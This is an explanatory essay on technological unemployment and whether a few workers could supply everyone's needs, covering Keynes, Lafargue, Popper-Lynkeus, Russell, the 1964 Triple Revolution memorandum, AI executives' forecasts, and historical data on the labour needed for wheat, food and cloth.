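# Technological Unemployment and the Claim That a Few Workers Could Supply Everyone

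## What exactly is being claimed?

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by labour-saving methods spreading faster than people find new uses for labour. The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), but the worry is older. Power looms put hand-weavers out of work during the Industrial Revolution, and by the 1820s leading economists were arguing over whether such job losses could last.

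The idea of technological unemployment usually comes with a second claim, that machines have raised labour productivity (output per hour worked) so much that a small group of workers could make enough for a whole population. Some people who hold this view look forward to a life with little work, while others fear for everyone outside the small group.

Artificial intelligence has revived both ideas. At a White House event in September 2026, Elon Musk predicted an "age of abundance" from humanoid robots and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and expected demand for human labour to rise (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, expect that demand to vanish as AI improves, according to a survey of opinion, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Musk disagrees with them about jobs, but hardly at all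 about how much machines will be able to make.

People often run three claims together. The *supply claim* is that a few workers could meet everyone's material needs. The *jobs claim* is that the others will therefore have no paid work. The *income claim* is that the gains will go to a few people rather than reach everyone as income or free time. The supply claim is about what is technically possible, and it can be true of a country where everybody has a job. The other two are about markets, property and law, and they follow from the supply claim only with further premises about what people want, what employers will pay workers and who owns the machines.

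### Unemployment from machines and from recessions

In a recession people lose their jobs because spending has fallen. Firms cut output and then staff, and they hire again, usually after a delay, once spending recovers. Keynes distinguished this from technological unemployment. Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 gave governments the tools to fight slumps. Keynes's earlier essay dealt with the joblessness that labour-saving methods cause even without a slump.

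Economists now sort unemployment into three types, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2025). Cyclical unemployment comes from recessions. Frictional unemployment is the short gap while someone looks for the next job. Structural unemployment is a lasting mismatch between workers and the available jobs. Its causes include trade, changing tastes and new technology, so technological unemployment belongs in this group. The distinction matters for policy because, as Oner (2010) explains in *What Constitutes Unemployment?*, boosting consumer demand can push unemployment below its long-run average only for a time and leads to higher inflation later.

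Official figures do not show which kind of unemployment a given person is experiencing. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts unemployed Americans into people who lost a job, people who left one and people starting or resuming a job search, but does not list those replaced by a machine separately. It counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. The workforce (the bureau's "labor force") is the unemployed plus everyone in work. In October 2026 it came to 170.7 million people, of whom 7.1 million, or 4.1%, were unemployed.

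Someone who loses a job to a machine and stops looking for another drops out of both numbers. In the same month, 6.0 million Americans outside the workforce wanted a job, and another 4.8 million worked part-time but wanted full-time work. Mechanisation could therefore put many people out of work while the headline unemployment rate barely moved, so a test of the jobs claim also has to look at the share of all adults who have a job, which was 59.3%.

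### What everyone has to be supplied with

The claim that a few workers could supply everyone is only as precise as its list of needs. Strictly, a need is something a person must have to avoid harm, whereas people can want anything. But what people count as a need changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives computers, television sets, refrigeration and central heating as examples of things that people once thought of as wants and now widely treat as needs.

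The lowest standard is subsistence, the goods a person needs to stay alive and able to work. Published lists of minimum goods and services set higher standards for a decent life. McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, used two such lists for the United Kingdom. The leaner one includes food, clothing, a mobile phone for each adult, nine years of schooling and 30 square metres of housing for a family of up to three. It leaves out computers, meals out, furniture, police and fire services. The fuller one starts with what groups of UK residents agreed was the least anyone should have to live on, and McElroy and O'Neill added university education, government and the upkeep of buildings and machines. It costs more than twice as much. The amount of work needed to meet "everyone's needs" depends heavily on which list is used, so an estimate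 means little without its list.

The claim should also distinguish goods, which a producer can store and ship, from services, which one person performs for another. Wheat, coats and phones are goods, while a lesson or a night's work on a hospital ward is a service. The phrase "material needs" suggests goods, and the most striking statistics are about farms and factories. But any list of needs above subsistence includes schooling and health care. Evidence that a handful of farmers can feed a country doesn't establish how many nurses and teachers it needs.

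### The arithmetic

One division turns a basket into a number of workers:

> workers needed per head of population = hours of labour that go into one person's needs in a year ÷ hours one worker works in a year

The hours on top should be the population's labour footprint, which is all the paid hours, at home and abroad, that go into what it consumes. That includes work on the farm, in the fertiliser plant, on the lorry and in the shop, as well as the work of keeping the machines running. McElroy and O'Neill cite an estimate that only 40% of the labour behind UK consumption takes place in the UK, so counting only British workers would make the country look far more self-sufficient than it is.

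In an invented example, a country has a million inhabitants, half of them in the workforce, which is about the usual proportion in rich countries. Meeting one person's needs takes 500 hours of labour a year, and a full-time worker works 1,600 hours, or roughly 35 hours a week for 46 weeks. Supplying everyone therefore takes 312,500 full-time workers, which is about 31% of the population (500 divided by 1,600) and 62.5% of the workforce.

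If productivity doubles, the same needs take 250 hours. If full-time workers still work 1,600 hours a year, 156,250 of them are enough, which is 31% of the workforce (the earlier 31% was a share of the whole population). The other 343,750 workers are not needed for this work.

The country could also share the work equally. This would have given each member of the workforce 1,000 hours a year before the doubling, and would give them 500 afterwards, or about eleven hours a week.

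| Invented country, workforce of 500,000 | Hours per person's needs | Hours per worker | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, full-time year | 500 | 1,600 | 312,500 (62%) |
| Before, work shared equally | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 (100%) |
| After productivity doubles, full-time year | 250 | 1,600 | 156,250 (31%) |
| After productivity doubles, work shared equally | 250 | 500 | 500,000 (100%) |

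The 343,750 could also go on working full time and make things that are not on the list of needs. They would supply 550 million hours a year, more than twice the 250 million that the needs now take. The same division is consistent with idle workers, shorter hours and extra output, and it gives no reason to expect one over the others.

The formula also treats all hours of work as interchangeable, though a country short of nurses cannot fill the gap with spare lorry drivers. It assumes everyone consumes the same basket of goods and services, and it leaves out unpaid work such as cooking and looking after one's own children, which somebody still has to do.

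Results in hours per week need particular care because they depend on how many people and weeks the author divides by. McElroy and O'Neill quote a figure of 19.6 hours of paid work a week for the average working-age person in the UK, then convert it to 27.4 hours in their own units, which allow for holidays and for ten years out of fifty without paid work. The amount of work is the same in both. McElroy and O'Neill (2025) also use their own units when they estimate that the fuller basket would take a 46-hour week, against 65 hours for what the UK consumes now.

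### What the jobs claim needs besides

The 343,750 spare workers will end up jobless only if people have run out of other things they want workers to do, which is the premise about wants. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how public speakers argue about AI risk, includes two optimists who trace fears of mass displacement to this premise and say that people wrongly assume the amount of work is fixed. Keynes himself allowed that one class of needs, those people satisfy to feel superior to their neighbours, may have no limit.

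History favours the optimists so far. *AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that employment kept growing over the long run as farms, factories and offices mechanised, because lower costs and new industries created demand for other labour, but it leaves open whether AI will follow the same course. Examining the premise means asking why the others have jobs if so few people grow food and make goods. Even if wants did run out, shorter hours could spread the remaining work, which raises the question of why higher output has not brought a fifteen-hour week.

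Endless wants are not enough to guarantee jobs, however. A new want creates a job only if a person can satisfy it at a wage that worker and employer both accept, so the jobs claim needs a premise about wages. Economists describe a job as a collection of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), automation displaces workers from their existing tasks, while new tasks counter this by giving people other work. If new tasks appear slowly, the wage employers will pay for the old skills can fall.

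Lower wages and unemployment are different outcomes. Oner describes how unemployment arises when pay does not adjust, either because workers refuse offers below some minimum of their own or because the law forbids employers to pay as little as they would like. Where pay does adjust, the same machine leaves people in work at a lower real wage, meaning their pay buys less. Technological unemployment and technological poverty are therefore alternatives to some degree, and a country can have either without much of the other.

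Higher productivity also doesn't determine whether wages rise or fall. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but the wage falls if AI can replace people easily enough. The ease of replacement required is beyond the range of existing estimates, so the model does not predict falling wages, but it shows that rising productivity alone cannot rule them out. Three questions bear on the wage premise: when machines can leave workers as a whole worse off, what happened to workers whose tasks were mechanised, and what would follow if machines could do all the work.

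The jobs claim is most likely to hold under the last of these, but even there it does not follow automatically. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work that people do. Running AGI takes compute, the computing capacity available for AI systems. Because compute is never free, a person who does a task saves some of it, and that saving is worth paying for. Wages therefore stay above zero, and on average they are higher than before AGI. Restrepo assumes a competitive economy that puts all labour to its most productive use, so involuntary unemployment cannot occur in the model. The result shows that machines able to do everything need not make human work worthless, but not whether real labour markets would adjust so smoothly.

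### What the income claim needs besides

The supply claim does not cover who gains when fewer hours produce the same goods. The usual measure of how income is divided is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that national income rises from 100 to 200 while total pay rises from 60 to 80 for the same number of workers. The labour share falls from 60% to 40%, but the average worker earns a third more.

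This also happens outside the example. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, though they also expect such shifts to bring serious social and political trouble. Restrepo's economy is the extreme case. People work and earn more than before, but output grows with the supply of compute while wages do not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. The income claim can therefore be true even when the jobs claim is false.

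It can also fail where the jobs claim is true, because jobless people may own shares in the machines, or a government may tax the owners and pay everyone an income. The premise therefore concerns who owns the machines and who has the power to bargain or tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, recounts the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that technical progress spreads prosperity widely only if an extra worker becomes more valuable to employers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Britain's hand-weavers had no such power, and wages stagnated while the looms raised output.

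*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the AI version of the worry, in which every industry could come to resemble natural resource extraction, with owners renting AI workers and needing no human ones. Who receives the income would then depend mostly on who owns the compute. If every household owned an equal share of it, people would be well off even if labour's share of income fell to zero.

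## Who has argued that a few workers could supply everyone, and on what grounds?

Versions of the claim that a few workers could supply everyone appeared long before computers, usually in arguments for a shorter working day. In *The Right To Be Lazy* (1883), the French socialist Paul Lafargue wrote that a woman knitting by hand made five meshes a minute while circular knitting machines made 30,000, so one minute of machine work equaled a hundred hours of hand work. Yet workers had lost the holidays that craftsmen in the old guilds enjoyed, and many begged for days of twelve hours or more.

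Lafargue used figures that Karl Marx had taken from the 1861 census of England and Wales. Farm labourers, textile workers, miners and metalworkers together numbered 2.7 million, or about 13% of a population of 20 million. There were 1.2 million domestic servants, slightly more than the workers in textile factories and mines combined, and Lafargue took this as proof of how much labour the rich wasted. But the 13% is a poor guide to how many workers the country needed, because it leaves out builders, tailors, railwaymen and shopkeepers, as well as the foreigners who grew England's cotton and much of its grain.

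Lafargue argued that consumption and raw materials limit how much work a society needs. By his account, workers did a year's worth in six months of twelve-hour days, then went hungry while the factories stood idle. Spread over the whole year, the same work would take five or six hours a day. His better-known demand, a legal limit of three hours, has a shakier basis. He claimed that after England cut the factory day by two hours, its output rose by almost a third in ten years, because more expensive labour pushes employers to buy better machines. He assumed that a much deeper cut would have a similar but stronger effect.

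The Austrian engineer Josef Popper-Lynkeus tried to calculate carefully how much labour it would take to supply everyone in *Die allgemeine Nährpflicht* (1912), whose title means roughly "the universal duty to provide nourishment". Linsbichler and Vianna Franco (2025) describe his method in *Universal basic income in Viennese Late Enlightenment*. He listed what a person needs in physical units, such as kilograms of bread and cubic metres of gas, multiplied these amounts by the population, and worked out how much labour each sector would need. His list covered food, housing, heating, clothing, health care, public services and transport, but he left fruit for later.

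He concluded that 7.2 million men and 4.6 million women, 17% of the population, could meet the basic needs of 70 million Germans by working about seven hours a day. That is between 300 and 370 hours of work a year for each person supplied, depending on whether the workers had a five-day or six-day week.

Popper-Lynkeus wanted to conscript these workers into a "nourishment army". Linsbichler and Vianna Franco give the term of service as thirteen years for men and eight for women, while the encyclopedia entry *Popper-Lynkeus, Josef (1838–1921)* gives twelve and seven, at 35 hours a week. After serving, nobody would have to work again, and everyone would receive the necessities for life. Private firms would go on selling luxuries to anyone who wanted to earn the money for them.

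His data were often second-hand, and his results differed from the economist Karl Ballod's similar estimates. The conscription put off even sympathisers such as Albert Einstein, who supported the guaranteed minimum in *To the Society ‘A Guaranteed Subsistence for All’* (1918) but thought a labour army would be highly uneconomical. He thought the wish to earn more and other people's disdain for those who do not work were enough to keep an economy going. A society in Vienna campaigned for the scheme until Germany annexed Austria in 1938, but no government adopted it.

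### Russell's four-hour day

The best-known statement of the idea is the British philosopher Bertrand Russell's *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), published two years after Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week. Russell argued that for most of history a family could produce little more than it needed to live, and warriors and priests took the small surplus. To take it with less force, they taught that work is a duty. Machines had since made it possible to give everyone leisure, he wrote, but people still believed work was a duty.

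Russell gives the example of workers who make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, until an invention lets them make twice as many. Pins are already so cheap that hardly any more would sell at a lower price. In a sensible world, Russell wrote, the pin-makers would switch to a four-hour day and everything else would stay the same. In the actual world they keep working eight hours and make too many pins, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. Total leisure is the same either way, but in the second case it takes the form of unemployment.

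Whether the pin-makers can afford a four-hour day depends on the price of pins. If the price stays the same, they earn as much in four hours as they used to in eight, and they receive the whole gain as free time. If competition halves the price, the gain goes to pin buyers, and a pin-maker working four hours earns half as much. Everybody can halve their hours without becoming poorer only if productivity doubles in most trades, so that half the pay buys what full pay used to buy.

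Russell's essay also gives a reason to doubt his pin example. Near the start, he rejects the idea that taking a job deprives someone else of a living, because people spend what they earn and their spending employs others. Likewise, if pins become cheaper, buyers have money left over for other things, which somebody has to make. The dismissed pin-makers may find work there, though perhaps after a long search or in another town.

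Russell thought that four hours' work a day would be enough to provide everyone with "the necessities and elementary comforts of life", though he did not say that people must stop there. Writing about Soviet Russia, he suggested cutting hours gradually and letting a popular vote decide at each stage between more leisure and more goods. His evidence for the figure of four was the First World War, and he had no list of goods or count of hours to support it.

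### Testing the wartime argument

Russell pointed out that during the war the Allies moved millions of people from ordinary production into the armed forces, munitions factories and government offices, yet unskilled wage-earners on the Allied side were physically better off than before or since. Borrowing could not explain this, he argued, because "a man cannot eat a loaf of bread that does not yet exist". He concluded that scientific organisation could keep a modern population in "fair comfort" on a small part of its working capacity.

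That answer holds for a country that borrows from its own citizens. A country that borrows from abroad can eat bread that foreigners have made, and Britain depended heavily on foreign food. Imports supplied about 60% of the energy in the British diet before the war, according to *The First World War and Working-Class Food Consumption in Britain* (Gazeley and Newell, 2010). *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) puts home production at 35% of the country's food needs. The labour needed to supply Britain therefore included the hours of overseas farmers, which Russell did not count.

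Britain also used up wealth it had built up earlier. According to the web page *World War I*, the economists Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison estimated that paying for the war cost the country about 10% of its domestic assets and 25% of its overseas assets. A country can do that for a few years, but it could not sustain a four-hour day that way permanently.

The national accounts show how much of its effort Britain could spare from civilian needs. Broadberry and Howlett (2014) compared the two world wars in *Lessons Learned?*, and the data for the second are a useful check on the first.

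| Britain | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output from the last pre-war year to the wartime peak | 13.2% | 27% |
| Rise in total employment, same years | 5.8% | 16.6% |
| Government spending at its peak, as a share of output | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| Consumer spending before the war, as a share of output | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| Consumer spending at its lowest, as a share of output | 60.2% | 51.9% |

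Even at the height of each war, more than half of a larger national output went to consumers. In both cases, multiplying the lowest share by the increased output gives about two-thirds of Britain's total prewar output. Two-thirds of an eight-hour day is more than five hours. The estimate is rough because the prices of consumer goods and munitions moved differently. It leaves out public services, such as schools, that people did not pay for as customers. It also includes luxuries bought by the rich, so a strict list of necessities would take less.

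Britain produced this larger output partly by putting more people to work. Women made up most of the increase in the working population in both wars, and in the second the country could also draw on the many people unemployed in 1938. Munitions workers also worked heavy overtime. The country's working capacity had therefore grown in ways that reduced leisure, whereas Russell treats the wartime effort as normal capacity with a large part diverted to fighting.

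People freed some of the remaining labour by putting off other work. Broadberry and Howlett found that construction spending rose little in either war and fell substantially in the later years, despite high inflation and, in the second war, bomb damage to repair. Coal output fell from 287 million tons in 1913 to under 228 million in 1918. By the same rough multiplication, civilian consumption also fell, by about an eighth in the first war and a sixth in the second, when the government rationed clothes and required plain designs.

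Russell was closer to being right about unskilled workers. In 1918 a government inquiry, the Sumner Committee, concluded that their families were slightly better fed than in 1914. The committee lacked a proper prewar survey, so Gazeley and Newell used original returns from a 1904 survey to make a fairer comparison. In a later version of their study, *The First World War and working-class food consumption in Britain* (2013), they found that working-class families maintained their calorie intake and that the gap between skilled and unskilled workers narrowed.

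But the food was worse in other respects. People ate more bread, margarine and sausages, but only a quarter to a third as much fruit and vegetables as before, which sharply reduced their intake of vitamins A and C. Jay Winter argues that most indicators of civilian health improved, while Niall Ferguson thinks he overstates the case.

The poorest gained partly because food was divided more equally. The government controlled the price of most staples, took over grain imports and, late in the war, rationed meat, sugar and butter. This supports Russell's view that organisation matters, but the organisation mostly changed who got the food and what kind it was. It also did not extend to every Allied country. In Russia, an Ally until the end of 1917, bread shortages helped bring down the Tsar.

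The Second World War gives better evidence that a country can feed its people with fewer resources. Before the war, imports met 70% of Britain's food requirements. Between 1939 and 1942, animal feed imports fell by 94% and wheat imports by a third. Farmers ploughed up pasture, and by 1943 they were growing 81% more grain and 96% more potatoes while producing 36% less meat. People can live on much less land and shipping if they accept a plainer diet. But Britain also relied on American supplies under the Lend-Lease programme, and far less than half its workforce was free for leisure.

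### Almost unlimited capacity

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American activists and academics that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. It covered nuclear weapons, the movement for human rights and "cybernation", the signatories' word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They believed cybernation had created "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that would need less and less human labour (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964).

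Russell had wanted to share out the work, but the committee thought there would soon be too little of it to share. It saw the problem as the distribution of income through jobs. A machine that replaces a worker increases what the economy can make but takes away that worker's wage. Unemployed people cannot buy the goods the machines could produce, so firms do not produce them, and more workers lose their jobs. The committee called the link between income and jobs "the main brake" on production and asked the government to give every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

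The signatories reported that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average, and that a durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment had nevertheless stayed at or above 5.5% so far in the 1960s, and among Black teenagers it was about 30%. Counting people who had given up looking, the signatories estimated that more than 8 million Americans without work wanted a job, twice the official figure. They also claimed that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts.

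These numbers show a weak labour market but not unlimited capacity. At 3.5% a year, output per hour takes about twenty years to double. The three years also followed a recession, when productivity usually rises quickly as firms get busy again. The committee also called for up to a million new homes a year, 100,000 extra teachers a year, dams and rapid transit systems, and counted the resulting jobs as a benefit. If machines could already supply everyone with little help from people, this work would not have needed so many workers. Two of the signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, saw the problem and recorded their view that such job-creating measures belonged to the old economy.

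Congress set up its own inquiry later in 1964. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. The commissioners agreed that productivity was growing faster than before the Second World War, at about 3.2% a year compared with 2%, but much of the difference came from farming. They found no sharp break in the pace of technical change and did not expect one in the next ten years.

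The commission blamed high unemployment mainly on spending that had grown too slowly to keep up with rising productivity and a growing workforce. Machines could determine which workers lost their jobs, but the level of demand determined how many people were out of work overall. The commissioners wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Their policies were closer to the memorandum's than this suggests, since they recommended public service jobs for people who could not find others and a minimum income for poor families.

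What happened next supported the commission's diagnosis. Taxes fell in 1964, spending rose, and unemployment dropped from 5.2% that year to 3.8% in 1966. A defender of the memorandum could reply that the Vietnam War helped, and the committee had warned that military and space spending was hiding the true extent of joblessness. But defence has since shrunk to a much smaller part of the American economy, while total employment has more than doubled. Productivity growth also slowed sharply after 1973, whereas the memorandum's argument implied that it would speed up.

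### The 20:80 society

The worry returned in the 1980s, when the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that engines had replaced, and again in the 1990s alongside fears about globalisation. Its most quoted number comes from *The Global Trap* (1996), by the journalists Hans-Peter Martin and Harald Schumann. They describe a meeting at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco in September 1995, where some participants expected 20% of the working-age population to be enough to keep the world economy going in the 21st century. The other 80% would live on some mixture of charity and light entertainment, which Martin and Schumann say the former US national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski called "tittytainment".

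The meeting did take place, as the first State of the World Forum, which Mikhail Gorbachev's foundation organised and several hundred politicians, business leaders and academics attended. However, the evidence for the conversation about 20:80 is Martin and Schumann's own account. They reported a prediction that people made in discussion, and later writers who present the figure as a plan that the world's elite agreed on go well beyond that.

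The book also gives no calculation for the 20%. Around two-fifths of the world's workers farmed in the mid-1990s, so the number was far too low as a description of the time. As a forecast, it conflates the supply claim with the jobs claim. Popper-Lynkeus's figure of 17% of all Germans is similar, but he was estimating the workforce needed to produce a list of necessities, and he expected other people to keep working in luxury trades.

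### Optional work

Technology executives have recently made the supply claim in its broadest form. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told television host Jimmy Fallon in February 2025 that "making things and moving things and growing food" would in time be "basically solved problems". He also expected AI to make good medical advice and tutoring free within about ten years, which extends the claim from goods to services. He thought people would keep some activities for themselves, such as baseball, because nobody wants to watch computers play it.

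Elon Musk went further at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, where he predicted that "work will be optional" in ten to twenty years. He compared a future job to growing vegetables in the back garden, which is harder than buying them but which some people enjoy. The forecast depends on robots that can do most physical work cheaply, and Musk's company Tesla is developing such robots for sale. Neither he nor Gates gave a list of goods or estimated how many hours people would still have to work.

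Work is optional only for someone with another source of income. Musk has spoken of a "universal high income", so his prediction depends on a political decision as well as a technical advance. At the White House event in September 2026, he expected demand for human labour to rise. That is consistent with optional work only if many people who no longer need a wage still choose to earn one, or if the robots take longer to arrive.

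Sam Altman has used the supply claim to argue that jobs will survive. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, he imagined a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at today's jobs. The farmer would see plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries, and would conclude that most people now have "fake jobs" and are only playing games. Altman expects the jobs of the far future to look just as fake to us and to matter just as much to those who do them. The farmer example also implies that, for food at least, the supply claim came true some time ago. The survey of opinion on AI's future attributes a less hopeful view of work to Altman.

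## How much labour does it take to feed, clothe and equip one person?

American records of the labour used to produce wheat go back to the early nineteenth century. They count only hours worked on the farm, a narrower measure than the labour footprint, but they show how the labour needed for one basic good changed over two centuries.

Suppose a person uses 250 kg of wheat a year. As whole grain, that would supply about 2,300 kilocalories a day, nearly all the energy an adult needs. American farmers count wheat in bushels of 27.2 kg, so 250 kg is about 9.2 bushels.

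| Period | Farm hours per 100 bushels | Farm hours per tonne | Farm work behind one person's 250 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | 250–300 | 92–110 | 23–28 hours |
| 1890 | 40–50 | 15–18 | 3.7–4.6 hours |
| 1930 | 15–20 | 5.5–7.3 | 1.4–1.8 hours |
| 1965 | 5 | 1.8 | 28 minutes |
| 1975 | 3.75 | 1.4 | 21 minutes |
| 2022–25 | 2.6–3.4 | 1.0–1.2 | 15–19 minutes |

The hours up to 1965 are US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates reproduced in Bellis's *History of American Agriculture*. The 1975 figure is from Farm Equipment's *Productivity of Agriculture Has Continuously Improved* (2014). The last row combines the University of Minnesota's *Labor Hour Estimates* (2025), which gives 1.4 hours of work per acre for spring wheat and 1.8 for winter wheat, with the average yield of 53.3 bushels per acre from USDA's *Small Grains 2025 Summary* (2025).

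One person's wheat has therefore gone from about 25 hours of farm work a year to about 17 minutes, a roughly ninetyfold fall. In the 1830s farmers sowed by hand, cut the crop with sickles and beat out the grain with flails. By 1890 they had horse-powered seeders, binders and threshing machines, which removed about 21 of the 25 hours. Tractors, combine harvesters, fertiliser and better seed have since cut the remaining time by a factor of about fifteen.

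The latest figure is the least certain. It combines the Minnesota hours, which are averages from farms in eleven states that keep detailed records, with a national yield. Labour per acre also depends heavily on farm size. Langemeier's *Labor Standards* (2026) studied American crop farms from 2007 to 2024 and found that farms under 500 acres used six hours per acre and those over 2,000 used 1.7, according to Agri-Pulse's *Farm size significantly affects labor efficiency*. Weather changes the figure from year to year, because a farmer who has already ploughed and sown saves little work when the crop is thin. USDA's *Crop Production* (July 2026) forecast a winter wheat yield 15% below that of 2025.

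Olmstead warns in *Agriculture* that raw counts of farm workers may significantly overstate the fall in labour, because today's farmers have far more schooling and skill than those of 1850 or 1900. Some of the labour needed to produce food now goes into educating farmers, and these counts leave it out.

### The rest of the diet

Grain is the easiest food to mechanise. According to Hecht and McKibben's *Efficiency of Labor* (1960), output per hour on American farms in 1956–58 was more than six times its 1910–12 level for food grains, 2.7 times for vegetables and only about double for livestock. Tobacco growers still needed nearly two-thirds as many hours per unit as in 1910.

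Farms have since mechanised the production of many of these goods, but unevenly. On the farms in the Minnesota records, fattening a pig takes about 12 minutes of work in all, while a dairy cow takes 39 hours a year. Fruit still needs pickers because it bruises easily and ripens at different times on the same tree. Wages and contract labour made up 12% of costs across all American farms in 2017, but 39% on fruit and nut farms and 43% in greenhouses and nurseries, according to The Packer's *USDA report cites rising farm labor costs but also rising productivity*.

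A better estimate for the whole diet starts from all the hours worked on farms. Durost and Black's *Changes in Farm Production and Efficiency, 1977* puts the total at 4.7 billion: 2.5 billion on crops, 1.5 billion on livestock and 0.7 billion on upkeep and other work not tied to a single product. Divided among about 220 million Americans, this is about 21 hours each per year, sixty times the 21 minutes for wheat. It somewhat overstates the farm labour needed for what Americans ate, because almost a third of the harvested land grew crops for export.

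Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, counts 2.6 million on-farm jobs in 2022, one for every 128 Americans. Even if every job were full-time, and many are not, that would be around 16 hours of work a year per American. Farm employment is also no longer falling everywhere. USDA's *Employment in U.S. agriculture grew 10 percent between 2010 and 2024*, which covers only wage workers, reports a rise from 1.07 to 1.18 million jobs, with most of the growth in livestock and in firms that supply crews and services to crop growers.

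### Who else feeds people

Farm organisations often quote the number of people one farmer feeds, which USDA estimated at 9.8 in 1930, 25.8 in 1960 and 75.7 in 1980. (Bellis lists 75.8 for 1970, but Farm Equipment lists 47.7, so Bellis has probably put the 1980 figure in the wrong decade.) The farmer doesn't feed these people alone, however. In 1800 an American farm bred its own draught animals, grew their feed and spread their manure, and all of this counted as farm work. A modern farm buys tractors, diesel and fertiliser, and the people who make them are counted as factory or refinery workers.

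Hecht and McKibben tried to include these people in the calculation. From the beginning of the Second World War to 1958, output per hour of farm labour rose by a little more than 150%. Once they added the hours of workers in the industries that supplied farms, the rise was only about 50%. Between the wars, when farmers bought fewer supplies, the same correction lowered the gain only from about 40% to 30%.

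They also checked whether machines still save labour after counting the hours spent making them. A two-row corn picker cost $2,000 to $2,400, and they estimated that it took about 1,100 hours of work to make and deliver. It saved five hours per acre at harvest, or 400 hours a year on a farm with 80 acres of corn. Within three harvests, the picker had saved more labour than it had taken to make and deliver. A milking machine could do so in less than a year.

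More recent data support this. In *Measuring the Agricultural Supply Chain* (2026), Hueth, Dunn and colleagues trace American farms' 2017 purchases back through every stage of supply, including the firms that sell chemicals to pesticide makers. These suppliers accounted for 1.56 million American jobs, or 1.28% of private jobs, compared with 0.88% in farming, fishing and forestry. This comparison somewhat overstates the suppliers' relative size, because 0.88% is only about 1.1 million jobs and so seems to leave out most self-employed farmers. On Kassel's count of farm jobs, which is more than twice as large, there are about six supplier jobs for every ten on farms.

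Far more people work between the farm and the plate than on farms. Kassel puts all jobs in farming, food and related industries at 22.1 million, or 10.4% of American employment, against 1.2% on farms. That is one job for every fifteen Americans, compared with one farm job for every 128. The wider figure leaves out most of the suppliers, but it includes restaurants and textile mills, so it is too broad a measure of the work needed to feed people. Hecht and McKibben noticed that food processors had taken over most of their tasks from housewives rather than farmers, so part of the growth in paid food work is cooking that people used to do at home without pay.

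USDA estimates that farms added 6.7 cents to each dollar that Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024. Food took 12.9% of household budgets that year, according to USDA's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, so less than one cent of each dollar a household spends pays for farming itself. Labour is a small part of farm costs. Vocke and Ali (2013), in *U.S. Wheat Production Practices, Costs, and Yields*, found that an acre of wheat cost $263 in 2009, of which $70 went on machinery, $43 on fertiliser and about $18 on labour, including the farmer's own unpaid time.

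### The farm share of the workforce

| Share of workers in farming | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801–1820 | 72% | 36% | |
| About 1850 | 64% | 22% | |
| About 1900 | 38% | 9% | |
| About 1950 | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| 2000 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 2022–23 | 1.2% | 1% | 23% |

The American figures come from Olmstead and Kassel. The British figures up to 1951 come from *British Economic Growth* (1962) by the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, and the later ones are rounded estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The Chinese figures come from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Definitions differ between sources, and the most recent American figure is a share of jobs, not of people.

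Britain moved workers out of farming early, partly because of productivity and partly because of trade. English farmers were already productive by European standards in 1800, but by 1900 only 9% of British workers farmed because farmers in the Americas and elsewhere grew so much of the country's food. The share of workers in farming has fallen fastest in China, from half to less than a quarter in just over twenty years. Where people who left farming found other work depended on demand for other goods and services.

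The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, counted 892 million people working in agriculture worldwide in 2022, or 26.2% of all workers. The share was 48% in Africa and 5% in Europe. The FAO later reported 916 million for 2023, including forestry and fishing. Adding food processing, transport and trade brings the total to nearly 1.3 billion people, about two workers in five.

### Cloth

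Spinning was the first industry in which machines cut labour on this scale. In *The Spinning Mule* (1970), Harold Catling estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds (45 kg) of cotton into fine yarn. By his estimates, Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that drew out and twisted many threads at once, cut this to about 2,000 hours around 1780, power-driven mules to 300 in the 1790s, and the self-acting mule to 135 by about 1825. Coarser yarn for everyday clothes took far less time to spin by hand, so machines saved less labour on it.

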